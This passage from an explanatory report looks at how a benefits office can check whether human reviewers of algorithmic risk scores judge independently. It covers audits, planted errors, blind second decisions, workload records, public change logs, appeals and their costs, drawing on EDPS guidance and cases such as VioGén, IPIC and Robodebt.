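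The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers rely on a system. Its guidance, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says that officers may agree this often because they trust the tool, but it questions whether they exercise their own judgment. The two reviewers in the table with a 5% override rate also follow the system in 95% of cases.

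An auditor who checks only overrides would catch the random reviewer, since nearly all of that reviewer's overrides are mistakes, but would have nothing to check for the reviewer who never overrides. To find that reviewer's errors, the auditor has to read a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the algorithm. If 5% of these agreements are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). If only 1% are wrong, the auditor needs a sample of 299 for the same chance.

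These figures optimistically assume that the auditor recognises every error. Auditors who see the score and the decision first may defer to them as the reviewer did, so they should read the file and form their own view before seeing either. Even then, they can find only mistakes that are evident from the file.

The EDPS adds that sampling comes too late for people already harmed by a wrong decision, and that errors in cases outside the sample may never be corrected. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. The office should still draw part of the sample at random, because errors can also occur in cases that look safe.

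Managers can game an audit by choosing easy files or friendly auditors. The TSA tests its screeners by sending people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. According to the GAO, the TSA concluded in 2015 that earlier results from one such programme were unreliable and had probably overstated screeners' performance, and it hired a contractor to run independent tests. The EDPS guidance describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust into the institution. This includes giving auditors fixed terms or rotating them so that they don't come to share the interests of the people they check.

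### Second decisions without the score

For some files, the office can ask a second person to decide without seeing the score or the first decision, so that the first judgment doesn't influence the second. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel form of double-checking from the sequential kind, where the second person confirms or challenges the first decision.

Suppose the two decisions differ on 20% of files. People who decide without a score also disagree with each other, so the office needs to measure that disagreement by sending some files to two people who both work without the score. If they also disagree on 20% of files, the comparison gives no evidence that the score is changing decisions. If pairs who both see the score disagree on only 6%, the score has made their decisions more alike, though they may now share its mistakes.

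Having a second reviewer decide each case is expensive because they have to do the whole job again. Becker and colleagues report that having two people search for rare targets reduced misses in one study but not in another, and they warn that a second searcher may cost too much in practice. The check also fails if the second reviewer can look up the score or ask the first reviewer about the case. An office with one shared computer system would have to restrict the second reviewer's access to the score.

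A cheaper version has the same reviewer record a decision before seeing the score. In the heart-sound study, this did not help people reject wrong outputs. But as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, it does record every time someone changed their mind. An auditor can then see how often reviewers abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. A reviewer in a hurry can defeat this measure by entering a quick guess and waiting for the score.

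### Written reasons and equal paperwork

To be useful, a reviewer's reason must cite a fact in the file. The claimant can dispute a reason such as "The payslip of 3 May shows 20 hours' work", and the auditor can check it, but "high risk score" gives them nothing to dispute or check.

Written reasons are still weak evidence that a reviewer judged independently. Most files contain facts that could support either decision. A reviewer who sees a high risk score may mention that the claimant moved house three times, but might have mentioned years of punctual rent payments if the score had been low. Both reasons would be true, and the reviewer could sincerely believe either. The analysts in Anthropic's trial often repeated the agent's arguments as their own. Reviewers can also paste in stock sentences or have a language model write the explanation.

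A score swap can reveal whether the score influences which facts reviewers cite. It does if, for example, they mention house moves in 40% of the files that show the less favourable score and in 15% of those that show the more favourable one. This use of score swaps is only a proposal. A simpler check is to compare a sample of cited facts with the files and count how often the same sentence appears.

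Many systems require reviewers to give reasons only when they disagree with a recommendation. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend immigration actions such as deportation. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to the campaign group Privacy International. When the group complained to the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, in 2025, it quoted lawyers who said that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving reasons. According to an ICO document, the Home Office has said that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Even without targets, an official with many cases can save time by accepting recommendations.

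Equal paperwork removes this incentive, but it does not detect anything. Making it less work to disagree might produce more overrides without making decisions more accurate, as in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. Equal paperwork also has not had the kind of field test that score swaps have. The rule has to cover approvals as well as forms, because an office could otherwise equalize the forms and still require a supervisor's signature only for overrides.

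### Time and workload records

Most case-management software can record when a reviewer opened a file, which documents they read and when they decided. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking these records for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, complicated cases that take no longer than simple ones, and reviewers who stop asking for further information when the stakes rise.

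None of these signs proves careless work, because an experienced reviewer may have become faster. It is more useful to know that a reviewer never opened the claimant's letter than how long the file was on the screen, since a file can stay open during a coffee break.

The records are easy to collect, but collecting them reduces reviewers' privacy. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers might reuse the data to rate staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If managers reward long reading times, reviewers will record longer times whether or not they read more carefully.

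Workload records often reveal more about managers, because they show whether anyone could have read the files properly in the time allowed. According to the EDPS, Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients. Many worked under targets that rewarded volume and processed the notices without a proper review.

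An auditor should collect caseload targets and managers' instructions along with the decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that, where managers measure throughput, overriding a system should not harm a reviewer's career. An office can check this by comparing the appraisals of reviewers who override at different rates but make similar numbers of mistakes.

### A public log of changes

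A claimant refused a benefit in March may learn that someone in the same circumstances received it in April. If the office kept a public log of changes to its model and cut-offs, the claimant could check whether either had changed in between. A similar log would have shown when the US immigration detention tool stopped recommending release.

Each entry in the update log should give the date, the change and the reason for it. The office should also run the old and new versions on the same past cases and publish how many recommendations changed in each direction. Suppose that, out of 1,000 recommendations, an update changes 30 to "pay" and 30 to "refuse". The overall refusal rate stays the same, so anyone watching only that rate would miss the change, but the log would include all 60.

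Each update to the log takes an analyst a few hours. The counts matter because an office can make the log useless by writing "performance improvements" in every entry. Publishing exact cut-offs may help people manipulate their applications. Where that is a serious risk, the office could publish the number of changed recommendations immediately and the details later, or show the details to an outside auditor. Laux's proposal also calls for institutions to publish how they oversee their systems and the results of any tests of that oversight. A log this detailed remains a proposal, and it would help claimants only if the office stated in its decision letters which version of the tool it had used.

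### Appeal to someone who decides afresh

Claimants know things that no auditor can find in the file. For example, a person whose employer reported the wrong leaving date can explain the mistake and send proof. The EDPS recommends clear ways to appeal and suggests using complaints to find groups for whom the system works badly.

The person who hears the appeal should decide the case from scratch, without seeing the score. If they ask only whether the original decision was reasonable, they may uphold a refusal they would not have made. They also need the authority to replace the original decision, and they should not work for the manager whose targets that decision helped to meet.

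Appeals only expose mistakes that someone contests. People who wrongly received a benefit have no reason to complain, so an office learns almost nothing from appeals about errors in their favour. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, and an office can lower it further by setting short deadlines or writing confusing letters. The office can look for uncontested wrongful refusals by auditing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

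After each successful appeal, the office should also search for other people affected by the same fault and correct the decisions about them, even if they never complained. Appeals are an established legal remedy, but each office would have to measure how well they correct errors that come from scores.

### What the checks would cost

The table gives a rough monthly time budget for the invented office. The times are assumptions, so a real office should replace them with its own.

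| Measure | Amount per month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 48, at 45 minutes each to prepare and review | 36 |
| Audits | 60 agreements and 60 overrides, at 20 minutes each | 40 |
| Second decisions without the score | 96 files, at 15 minutes each | 24 |
| Written reasons | 4,800 files, at 1 minute each | 80 |
| Total | | 180 |

The reviewers spend 1,200 hours a month reading files, so these checks add 15% to that time. To keep deciding 4,800 files, the office would need one and a half more full-time staff. Appeals, software and a second model would cost extra.

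Writing reasons takes almost half of the hours. The office could save time by requiring reasons only for refusals, whether or not the reviewer agrees with the recommendation. Accepting a recommendation to refuse would then take more work than overriding it. This would tilt decisions towards claimants, which may be a good policy, but the office should choose it openly.

### Testing reviewers on real cases

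A score swap affects the people being scored. Lee and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board and used two models that they considered equally defensible, but they acknowledge that an applicant shown with the less favourable score bore a real consequence of the design.

The best argument for the test is that some people bear that consequence even without it. When an office uses only one of two equally good models, the people whom that model happens to score lower are at a disadvantage every time they apply. The swap spreads this disadvantage by chance and lets the office measure it. But this argument does not help a person who loses a benefit during the test, and it fails if the office has good evidence that one model is better.

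The office can reduce the harm by reviewing again every case it refused after showing the reviewer the lower of two conflicting scores. The test uses the first decision, so a later correction does not affect the result. With 780 files in the test and a refusal rate of about half, the office would have to reread roughly 200 files, which would take 50 hours. Where even a temporary refusal could cause serious harm, the office should test reviewers on closed files instead, though they may behave differently if they know their decisions will have no effect.

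The office can plant errors without putting anyone at risk by using fictional people or disguised copies of closed files and having its software block any letter or payment. Putting a wrong score on a live case would be much harder to defend, because a reviewer who missed it could harm the claimant through an error the office introduced deliberately.

Planted errors also deceive staff, so the office should tell reviewers in advance that it plants errors and how it will use the results, but not which files contain the errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. The EDPS warns against blaming an individual for a failure that the work's design made likely. If half the reviewers miss the same planted error, managers should first look at the screen, the training and the caseload.

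### Keeping reviewers able to judge

Oversight can get worse even if the system and the rules stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an automated system erodes the skills needed to oversee it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". In 1983 Bainbridge observed that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator gets less practice at the job and has to step in only when something unusual goes wrong.

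Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied on AI for long periods became less vigilant and thought less critically. Their paper is about AI agents that carry out many steps, and it argues for a position without testing it. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns a result for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts. A risk score is more like a search result, so their reply applies less well to the benefits office. But a reviewer who has never assessed a claim without a score may still lack the knowledge to recognise a bad score.

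Their suggested remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks and enforced breaks. Second decisions without the score can serve as practice as well as a check. In the invented office, each reviewer would make about ten of these decisions a month, or 2% of their work. Nobody knows whether that is enough. To find out, the office could test reviewers once a year on closed files with known answers, without scores, and increase the practice if their results decline.

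Training should also show reviewers how the system fails. The EDPS advises including examples of wrong recommendations and cites research in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias. The institution can use planted errors that reviewers missed as examples.

Motivation matters too. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, warns that overseers may feel useless when a highly accurate system leaves them little to contribute, and it argues that effective oversight depends on the quality of the job. Planted errors may help by giving overseers something to find. In the research that Becker and colleagues cite, baggage screeners said threat projection made their job more engaging.

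### When to remove the reviewer or the score

Some offices will find that review makes decisions worse. If e is the share of scores that are wrong, c the share of wrong scores that reviewers catch, and f the share of right scores that they reject, review reduces errors only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

An institution can estimate c by planting errors, and audits help it estimate e and f. Suppose 5% of scores are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of them. Review then reduces the number of errors only if reviewers reject fewer than about 3.2% of the right scores. If they reject 5%, 1,000 cases end with about 68 errors, compared with 50 without review. This calculation counts all errors equally, so an office that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful payment should give wrongful refusals more weight.

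The office should first try smaller caseloads, better evidence and training. If these fail, it may do better to automate the decision and spend the reviewers' time on appeals. Automation suits decisions with a clear rule and facts that the claimant can check, such as renewing a travel discount for everyone over 65. The claimant must be able to notice a mistake and get it corrected before it does lasting damage. A family that would lose its home while waiting for an appeal needs a person to review its case before the decision. In the EU, the office would also need to meet one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Automation removes arbitrary differences between reviewers but leaves those that come from the choice of model.

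For other decisions, the office should not use a score at all. Gaube and colleagues warn that people sometimes cannot oversee a system effectively, and that a poorly designed role can make them responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. The EDPS says that institutions should reject some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, instead of relying on reviewers to correct them. Green's proposal to demand proof before adoption would stop such systems earlier.

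A lawful score may also be too weak to be worth using. If equally accurate models give conflicting recommendations for a large share of claimants, and reviewers decide just as well without a score, showing one adds an arbitrary influence with little benefit. The office can learn this from its second decisions if it can tell which decisions were right. Second decisions remain useful after the office drops the score, because they show how often a claimant's result depends on which official reads the file.
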